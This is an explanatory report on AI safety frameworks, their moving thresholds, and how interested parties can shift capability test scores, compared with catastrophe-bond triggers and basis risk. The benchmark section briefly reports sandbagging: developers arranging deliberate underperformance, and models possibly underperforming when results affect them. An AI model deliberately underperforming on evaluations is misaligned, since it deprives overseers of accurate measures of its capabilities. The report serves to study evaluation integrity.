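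Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a demanding standard only partly explains the low scores. The gap between that hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent versus 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

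All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. A measurable version might allow at most one chance in 100,000 a year of an accident that kills a thousand people. The assessors argue that a company without such a figure still implies a tolerance through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see that tolerance or notice when it loosens. The objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to that precision, so a company could claim to meet almost any number. But a company that stated a figure would still have to publish an estimate that others could challenge.

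The scores are based on companies' documents, so they don't show whether a company follows a practice it never wrote down or breaks a commitment that earned full marks. The team acknowledges that it judged the presence of commitments more than their quality. Anthropic's 34 percent is also for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

### Thresholds and promises that moved

Companies have often rewritten their frameworks, and some of the changes removed a threshold or made it harder to cross. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. Under the first version of its framework, a model would have been Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI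 said that the framework covers a specific definition of severe harm, which persuasion did not fit. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", accepting that society also has to respond to persuasive machines but denying that this let OpenAI "off the hook".

The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes the clause to competitive pressure. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment. But a rival's weaker safeguards can still change what an OpenAI finding requires, even if the finding was correct.

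Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it cannot "commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

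That argument is reasonable, and any developer can use it at any time. The SaferAI team had warned two months earlier that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. Anthropic did retain a conditional promise. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past its research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when Anthropic itself judges that it no longer has a significant lead.

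Smaller revisions can matter as much because of their timing. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated that standard for Claude Opus 4. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal the model made little difference. That reasoning may be sound, but a company about to make a finding is in a poor position to revise what the finding will require.

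Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard an honest definition can be. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years of progress in one, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. If "effective scale", a combined measure of computing and better methods, normally grows ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the doubling is measured against the usual pace of progress, not against the pace there would have been without AI's help. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to a third of its usual pace, and AI systems doing research bring it back to normal. They have tripled the speed of research compared with what it would have been, but the threshold remains uncrossed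 because the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. But this reading makes the threshold harder to cross than the alternative would, and Anthropic chose it while its own models were getting closer to the threshold.

Anthropic publishes a log of such changes, without which outsiders could not argue about them. The log also makes it harder to claim that the company only moves thresholds out of reach. In November 2026, on the eve of its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. If the company cared only about its share price, it might have waited until after the listing. But a warning about a model's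 power also advertises the model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics read Anthropic's similar warnings in June as business strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, drew the opposite conclusion from the November news and condemned the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

### What state laws add

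California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

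None of these duties gives an outside body the power to declare that a model has reached a threshold. The developer writes the threshold, applies it and reports the result. An Illinois auditor may criticise how a company reached its finding, but a yearly audit comes too late for most releases. The European Commission, by contrast, can classify a model itself.

The laws do make a published promise enforceable. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its published framework, although the SaferAI team notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so the maximum fine per violation is less than a millionth of the company's value. The fine also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because a promise to take measures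 "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The separation has an ordinary explanation, since each law defines its terms differently, but a lawyer could argue that a company that breaks only its voluntary policy has broken no law.

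### Who would decide under the autumn proposals

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would take part of the decision away from the developer. Amodei's November outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. Under the outline, the government could block risky training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the same time.

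The speed limit would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Somebody would have to rule that a model is much stronger than its predecessor, which would be a new kind of finding. A developer that wanted to avoid the wait could split one large advance into five small ones, none of which would seem large enough to require it.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, is more cautious about government power. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted for Claude Opus 4. A heavier burden on the government is partly defensible, because a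 ban costs a company far more than a classifier does. But the evidence about a model is on the developer's computers, and the government would need to obtain it before it could prove imminent danger. A biological weapon also takes time to make, so a risk could be serious long before a judge would call it imminent.

OpenAI's proposals rely on agreement among developers. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared triggers for a slowdown. In late November he suggested a common measure, and on November 30 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

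The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, up to p_N to the successive words of a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. An exam stops measuring improvement once a model can answer every question, a problem perplexity avoids. Laboratories could compare results if they used the same unpublished text and, because models divide text into pieces differently, the same unit.

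Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which leaves a serious gap when it is used as an indicator for a safety limit. It does not show whether people can still monitor what models do, which is what Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on. Bengio and colleagues also find that capabilities increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. These techniques can make a model far better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone would sometimes fail to trigger when it should. Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

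| Proposal | Finding that matters | Who would make it | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November outline | Training is too risky, or a model is much stronger than the last | Government could block training, with evidence from outside evaluators | Developers, at least for the risk assessments |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Catastrophic risk is imminent | A court, at the government's request | The government |
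| OpenAI's limits | A model has reached an agreed level relative to people | Open | The developer, which must demonstrate its safeguards |

Hashim and colleagues describe proposals by Californian legislators for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks it covers. The bill would set minimum federal requirements that states could exceed. Anthropic's draft would instead have overridden some state laws, though the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

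### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Some people who favor regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) considers Trump foolish for thinking no rules are needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

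*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Under liability law, a developer pays for the harm its product causes. This has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance whether a model is dangerous, so the industry has no threshold to shape. But a court can award damages only after the harm has occurred, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any developer could pay. Liability therefore works best for moderate accidents, not the extreme ones that the frameworks mainly exist to address.

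The charge of capture also fits some parts of the plan better than others. Embedded evaluators and a waiting period would burden Anthropic at least as much as its smaller rivals, and it has already adopted versions of both. The draft bill supports the charge better, because its high bar for intervention and its limits on state law would protect the companies at the frontier. The bill is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy, in which the company concluded in July that third parties should probably determine whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Under the draft that Politico published three months later, the government could override the developer only after persuading a judge that catastrophe was imminent.

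## How can an interested party change a capability test result?

A test score depends on more than the model. Someone has to define the capability, choose the tests and the model version, decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, and select which results to report. Any one of these choices can move a score across a threshold, and developers make most of them for their own models.

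Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies the law to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. If the result of the engineering examination in the hypothetical licence has no consequences, a model that scores 70 percent is probably quite good at engineering. If the licence ends at 70 percent, the developer has a reason to raise the score in ways that don't make the model better at engineering. Under a safety law, the developer has a reason to lower the score, so it may understate what the model can do.

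In every row of the table, the developer under the licence would want the higher score and the industrial firm would want the lower one. The developer under the safety law would also want the lower score, while a rival hoping to see that developer delayed would want the higher one.

| Choice | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Counting only desk work | Counting site visits and liability too |
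| Tests | Tasks with shortcuts or lenient marking | Tasks that current models are known to fail |
| Model version | A version tuned for the test | An early or restricted version |
| Elicitation | Good tools, careful prompts, a large computing budget | A bare prompt and a small budget |
| Training on test material | Questions or close copies in the training data | Leaving the whole subject out, which lowers the ability as well |
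| Attempts | Counting the best of many | Counting the first, or requiring all to succeed |
| Timing | Testing while a temporary improvement is in place | Testing before training is complete |
| Reporting | Publishing the best run | Publishing the weakest run |

### Tests that measure something else

A party can influence the result while the contract is still a draft, because that is when the parties settle the definition and the tests. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve scores on it. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is sometimes the odd one out, and a model can find it without reading the question. A model can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images, without seeing the images. PostTrainBench, which is meant to track progress towards AI that improves itself, gives an AI agent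 ten hours on one chip to train a small model. The best agents mostly do this by copying the worked answers of stronger models. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so a high score on PostTrainBench could falsely trigger a declaration of automated research.

Test designers can also make a score artificially low. Suppose they give 100 tasks to a leading model and keep only the 30 it fails, so that it scores zero on the finished test. A second model of equal strength would score 70 percent if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. As shash42 concedes, mistakes overlap in practice, so the jump would be smaller. But a firm that wanted its licence to last might welcome such a test when it signed, then lose the licence because scores jumped with little progress in capability.

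Faulty marking can also distort a result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for some time the usual test of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One problem required a function name that did not appear in the instructions. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent. A contract with a threshold of 90 percent on this test would have rewarded memory or lucky guesses.

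OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after leading models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of this test's tasks are broken too. Since only about 70 percent are sound, the best model must have passed some broken ones, and some tasks are indeed graded by checks that accept incomplete work. OpenAI published examples of the faults, but if a payment had depended on either test, the losing side would have had a strong reason to commission an audit.

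### Meta's two Mavericks

In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The experimental version ranked second. The Decoder (2025) reports that its answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. The version that anyone could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

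Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that the tested version was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena then changed its policy.

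Meta's defence explains the leaderboard entry better than the rest of the launch. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his admission also reflected on the company where he had led AI research. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats the case as a clear warning but accepts that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

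A trigger that refers to "the developer's model" has the same gap, because the developer in the licence could reach 70 percent with a version it never sells. The firm would then lose its cheap access without getting the engineer.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Developers could publish only the score of the version they preferred. Publishing the highest score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If luck gives the scores a standard deviation of σ, the highest of 10 will on average be about 1.5σ too high, and the highest of 50 about 2.2σ.

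The team tested the effect on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap was ordinary noise. It calculates that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It says LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also objects to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the amount of variation themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that simulation inconsistently,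 with a gain of 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little. But overlapping margins of error don't answer the complaint about selection, because a developer allowed to keep the higher-scoring of two identical copies still gains from the noise. New votes correct the error on a leaderboard that runs indefinitely, but they arrive too late for a contract that ends the day a score is published. LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until it had collected 2,000 votes after release, which would help if the contract also waited for those votes.

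A developer can use the same freedom to lower a reported score. It can run a safety test ten times and report only the lowest result, and nobody outside will know about the other nine runs.

### Seeing the questions beforehand

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well from memory, a problem developers call contamination. OpenAI suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, and used a separate model to check that the questioning had not given away the answers. All three models questioned could reproduce official solutions or exact details of some tasks. Gemini reproduced one task and its solution when given only the task's identification number.

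OpenAI says contamination is hard to avoid, both for its own model and for its rivals' models, because the tasks come from public code that many developers use for training. This is plausible, and it means a score can be too high even if nobody cheated. A developer that had cheated could also use this explanation as an excuse.

Deliberately training a model on material similar to a test can greatly raise its score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on a fixed amount of data, varying the share that came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised that share from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI, so the result proves nothing about the live leaderboard. That is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but a contract is likely to name a test like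 ArenaHard, with fixed questions and automatic marking.

Combining many tests gives some protection, but how much depends on how the scores are combined. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of the 24 tasks in one benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place among 4,507 models. The median was 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores, and 22 if it used the share of rivals that a model beat on each task, which counts narrow and huge wins equally. A trigger with a fixed threshold can be easier to reach than first place. If a model scores 40 percent on each of 24 tasks, and training on a task lifts that score to 100, each task adds 2.5 points to the average. The developer would then need to train on only eight tasks to reach a threshold of 60 percent.

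### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems under strict secrecy had not known about the funding.

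Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch explained that it needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor publicly, but admitted that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. The Decoder reports that Epoch also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

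There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the verbal agreement, but a counterparty with billions of dollars at stake would be unlikely to accept a verbal promise. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on its questions, for example by trying several training methods and keeping the one that scores best. The 50 withheld solutions would allow an independent check, but Epoch was still finalising that set after o3's launch.

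### Effort, attempts and timing

Elicitation can greatly affect a score without any change to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ordinary techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

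The computing budget during the test also affects the result. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a leading model has an 80 percent chance of completing. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. At the larger budget, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI. A developer could therefore hardly justify a small budget by the cost of a single run, although thousands of runs do become expensive.

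Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by a similar amount on FrontierMath, though the team used only 12 FrontierMath problems. Scores barely changed on HealthBench, a medical test. A developer that wanted a low score could therefore limit tokens on the tests where extra tokens help most.

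The same team let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any answer was right. This added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the test, compared with counting only the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was correct, which is feedback few engineers get at work.

The rule for counting attempts can affect the result more than the model does. If a model has a 50 percent chance of completing each task on any attempt and gets five independent attempts, it will complete about 97 percent of tasks at least once but only about 3 percent all five times. The developer would present the first figure as ability under the licence and the second as reliability under the safety law.

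A party can also use timing to change a result. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which rates tools that check computer code, identifies the risk that a vendor will improve its tool when it knows the tool is being measured, then change it back. A developer that fears a safety finding can seek a lower score by testing a model before its training is complete. Even an honest delay can change the result, since better tools and cheaper computing may raise an unchanged model's score.

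### One model, two scores

Suppose the safety law requires an outside review before release if a model completes at least 60 of 100 engineering tasks. The developer allows 1 million tokens per task, and its model completes 40. A government tester allows 10 million, and the same model completes 65. Both report their results truthfully, but the developer can release the model without a review only if its own result is the one that counts.

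Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises the score from 40 to 65. If the score rises by the same amount each time the budget is multiplied by a given factor, it reaches the threshold of 60 at 10^(20/25) million tokens, or about 6.3 million. Anyone who can set the budget above or below that figure can decide whether the review takes place. If the licence used the same test and threshold, the developer would report 65 and the firm would report 40.

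The two scores are compatible. The model can complete at least 65 of the tasks with 10 million tokens, and it completed 40 with fewer. The appropriate budget depends on the trigger's purpose. A safety review should consider what a determined attacker could afford. For the licence, the relevant comparison is between the cost of the tokens and an engineer's fee. If 10 million tokens cost $50 and an engineer charges $2,000 for the same task, a limit of 1 million is artificially low. If they cost $50,000, the firm can reasonably argue that nobody would replace an engineer at that price.

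### Why a failure proves less than a pass

A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but one that fails may have lacked a tool, a better prompt or more tokens rather than the ability. AISI's test *The Last Ones* simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 20 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete it with a larger budget.

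Safety policies nevertheless rely heavily on models failing capability tests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain that Google DeepMind typically uses its tests to argue that a model lacks the capability for serious misuse and so needs no safeguards. They acknowledge that a malicious user might put in much more effort than the testers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) predicts that evaluators will outperform amateurs but may not outperform hostile states, whose abilities are secret.

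A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when testers keep adding resources and the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues found that every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Even when a score levels off, it may reflect the limits of the testers' method. A pass proves ability only if the test is sound and the model has not seen the answers.

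This difference makes a score easier to push down than up. A developer has to do something that may leave traces to inflate a score, such as preparing a special version or adding test questions to the training data. It can lower a score by stopping early and saying that it ran out of time, which may be true. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as something developers might arrange to get a more favourable result from an outside test. Models themselves may also underperform when a result has consequences for them.

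## How do parametric triggers work, and what is basis risk?

Insurers have long dealt with customers who can influence the measurement that decides a payment. One remedy is a parametric trigger, which bases the payment on something the customer cannot change, such as the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane. A trigger of this kind would rule out most of the ways a developer can move a test score. But because the contract ignores the customer's actual losses, it will sometimes pay the wrong amount.

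### Inside a catastrophe bond

Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a high return in ordinary years and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers and governments use these bonds to get more cover than insurance companies alone would sell them. *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q2 2026* (2026), from the trade publication Artemis, puts the market at $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026.

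The party that wants the cover is called the sponsor. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (Ery and Koch, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a company set up for the purpose sells the bonds and invests the proceeds in very safe securities. The sponsor pays a premium, which investors receive on top of the interest from those securities. If no qualifying disaster occurs before the bonds mature, investors get all their money back. If one does, the company pays some or all of that money to the sponsor. Because the money is set aside before the disaster, the sponsor doesn't have to collect it from a reluctant or bankrupt insurer.

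Payment begins at a level called the attachment point and reaches the full amount at the exhaustion point. Suppose a $100 million bond attaches when the sponsor's losses reach $200 million and exhausts at $300 million, with the payout rising linearly in between. The sponsor would receive $50 million for a loss of $250 million. Before the sale, a modelling firm estimates how likely losses are to reach each point and how much investors should expect to lose in an average year.

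Jamaica's bonds follow this pattern, with the World Bank as intermediary. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the Bank sells the bond to investors and signs an insurance agreement with Jamaica on matching terms. Jamaica pays its premium to the Bank. After a storm, a third party called the calculation agent takes the storm's path and central pressure from the US National Hurricane Center and applies the contract's formula to work out what Jamaica should receive. Neither Jamaica nor the investors supply the data or do the calculation.

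### Four kinds of trigger

Ery and Koch distinguish four measures that can determine the payment. An indemnity trigger uses the sponsor's own losses. A modelled-loss trigger uses a computer model's estimate, based on the storm's features and a list of the property the sponsor insures. An industry-loss trigger uses the total losses of all insurers in the region, compiled by a specialist firm. A parametric trigger uses a physical measurement such as wind speed, air pressure or the magnitude of an earthquake.

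In the invented example below, a storm costs insurers $2 billion in total. One insurer, with 3 percent of the market, loses $80 million. The last column shows how much more that insurer would receive if it padded its claims by $10 million.

| Trigger | Basis of the payout | Payout | Loss not covered | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The insurer's own claims | $80 million | None | $10 million |
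| Modelled loss | The model's estimate of its losses | $70 million | $10 million | None, unless it also misreports its property |
| Industry loss | 3 percent of the market's losses | $60 million | $20 million | $0.3 million |
| Parametric | Wind speed at agreed weather stations | $50 million | $30 million | None |

The insurer can exploit an indemnity trigger without lying. It can settle claims generously at the investors' expense or, as Ery and Koch point out, sell more policies in the area the bond covers. Sponsors tend to prefer indemnity triggers because the payout matches their losses, while investors generally favour parametric ones. Indemnity triggers are still the most common, so many investors evidently accept the risk of manipulation. The contracts reduce this risk by limiting how much business the insurer can add and by resetting the attachment point each year.

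Reducing the sponsor's influence over a trigger usually increases basis risk because the sponsor holds much of the information needed to match the payout to the loss, such as which buildings flooded and what the repairs cost. Good public data can ease this trade-off. Ery and Koch propose a trigger for German windstorms that combines recorded wind speeds with estimates of the damage each speed causes, fitted to past insurance losses. Investors could check every step, whereas commercial modelling firms keep their assumptions secret. But the method needs a long record of storms and losses, and no comparable record exists for AI.

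### When the payout misses the loss

In *NatPar*, Assa (2026) writes basis risk as B = Y − P, where Y is the loss and P is the payout. If B is positive, the customer bears the shortfall, and if it is negative, the insurer or the investors bear the overpayment. Suppose a policy pays $100 million if a storm's central pressure falls to a set level and nothing otherwise. The table gives four equally likely storms, with amounts in millions of dollars.

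| Storm | Y | P | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong storm hits the capital | 100 | 100 | 0 | Payout matches loss |
| Weaker storm stalls and floods the capital | 70 | 0 | 70 | Shortfall from a missed trigger |
| Strong storm crosses nearly empty land | 10 | 100 | −90 | Overpayment from a false trigger |
| Strong storm hits the capital and the main port | 120 | 100 | 20 | Shortfall, although the trigger operated correctly |

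The average loss and the average payout are both $75 million. The seller could truthfully advertise that the policy pays, on average, what the customer loses, although it pays the wrong amount in three storms out of four. Assa therefore recommends reporting how often B exceeds various amounts in each direction. Here, one storm in four leaves a shortfall of more than $50 million and one in four brings an overpayment of more than $50 million. The customer can learn much more from these frequencies than from an average of zero.

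The port storm produces a shortfall because the loss exceeds the maximum payout. The stalled storm and the one over empty land produce larger errors because the policy pays either the full amount or nothing. Assa notes that all-or-nothing payouts can concentrate the mismatch in rare but large errors, which a graduated payout can reduce.

The calculation also depends on which losses the parties include in Y. That question divided observers after a hurricane passed Jamaica in 2024.

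### Jamaica's near miss

Donors paid for Jamaica's first catastrophe bond, which was issued in 2021 and covered up to $185 million. *World Bank should course-correct for more flexible CAT bond trigger conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024) reports that the bond expired without a payout, although hurricanes Grace and Ian had caused considerable damage. Jamaica itself paid about $10.5 million a year for the second bond, issued in 2024, which provided $150 million of cover.

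The 2024 contract divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. Low central pressure goes with strong winds, so the bond paid if a storm entered a box with a central pressure at or below that box's threshold. Payouts started at 30 percent of the bond, or $45 million, and rose with the strength of the storm.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, and officials declared the whole island a disaster area. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an early unofficial analysis, found that the storm had entered two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. The storm's reported pressure at its closest approach was 959 millibars and rising, above both thresholds, and Jamaica received nothing from the bond.

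Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that the catastrophe bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had tracked 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* quotes a researcher at Moody's who said the pressure missed the threshold by only one or two millibars. Meenan's 10-millibar figure fits the readings Artemis published for the boxes that Beryl entered. The smaller figure might refer to a neighbouring box, where the threshold was 960 millibars.

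Ahmed and Rambarran wrote their criticism for the V20, a group of finance ministers from countries vulnerable to climate change. They argue that the rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica exposed, at a cost of $42 million over the life of the bond. A storm could also do serious damage across the island without meeting the condition in any single box. They want to combine "hard" triggers, such as air pressure, with "soft" ones, such as a declaration of emergency, and point out that one of the World Bank's own credit lines already does this. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* describes the Bank's pandemic bonds as a similar earlier disappointment.

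World Bank officials replied that Jamaica had bought cover for rare disasters on clear terms. "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print," one of them told reporters. Another said that a bond that paid more often would cost more. For the 2024 bond, the modelling firm expected investors to lose 1.5 percent of their money in an average year, and Jamaica paid them about 7 percent, or roughly $4.70 for every dollar of expected payout. If a looser trigger had doubled the expected loss and investors had demanded the same ratio, the premium would have doubled to $21 million a year.

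This answers the demand for more frequent payouts better than it answers the complaint that the trigger measured the wrong thing. A formula could track losses more closely without paying more often, for instance by including rainfall and requiring lower pressure over empty sea. The Caribbean's regional insurance pool has a separate policy for excess rainfall. Ahmed and Rambarran expected that policy and the pool's cyclone policy to pay Jamaica about $26.6 million after Beryl.

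Under the proposed soft trigger, a declaration of emergency would release the money, and the government receiving the money could make that declaration itself. The trigger's supporters do not address this problem. Investors would charge for the risk. One investor, Plenum Investments, told Fortune that it liked Jamaica's parametric trigger because the trigger left little uncertainty after a storm.

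### Whether Beryl was a case of basis risk

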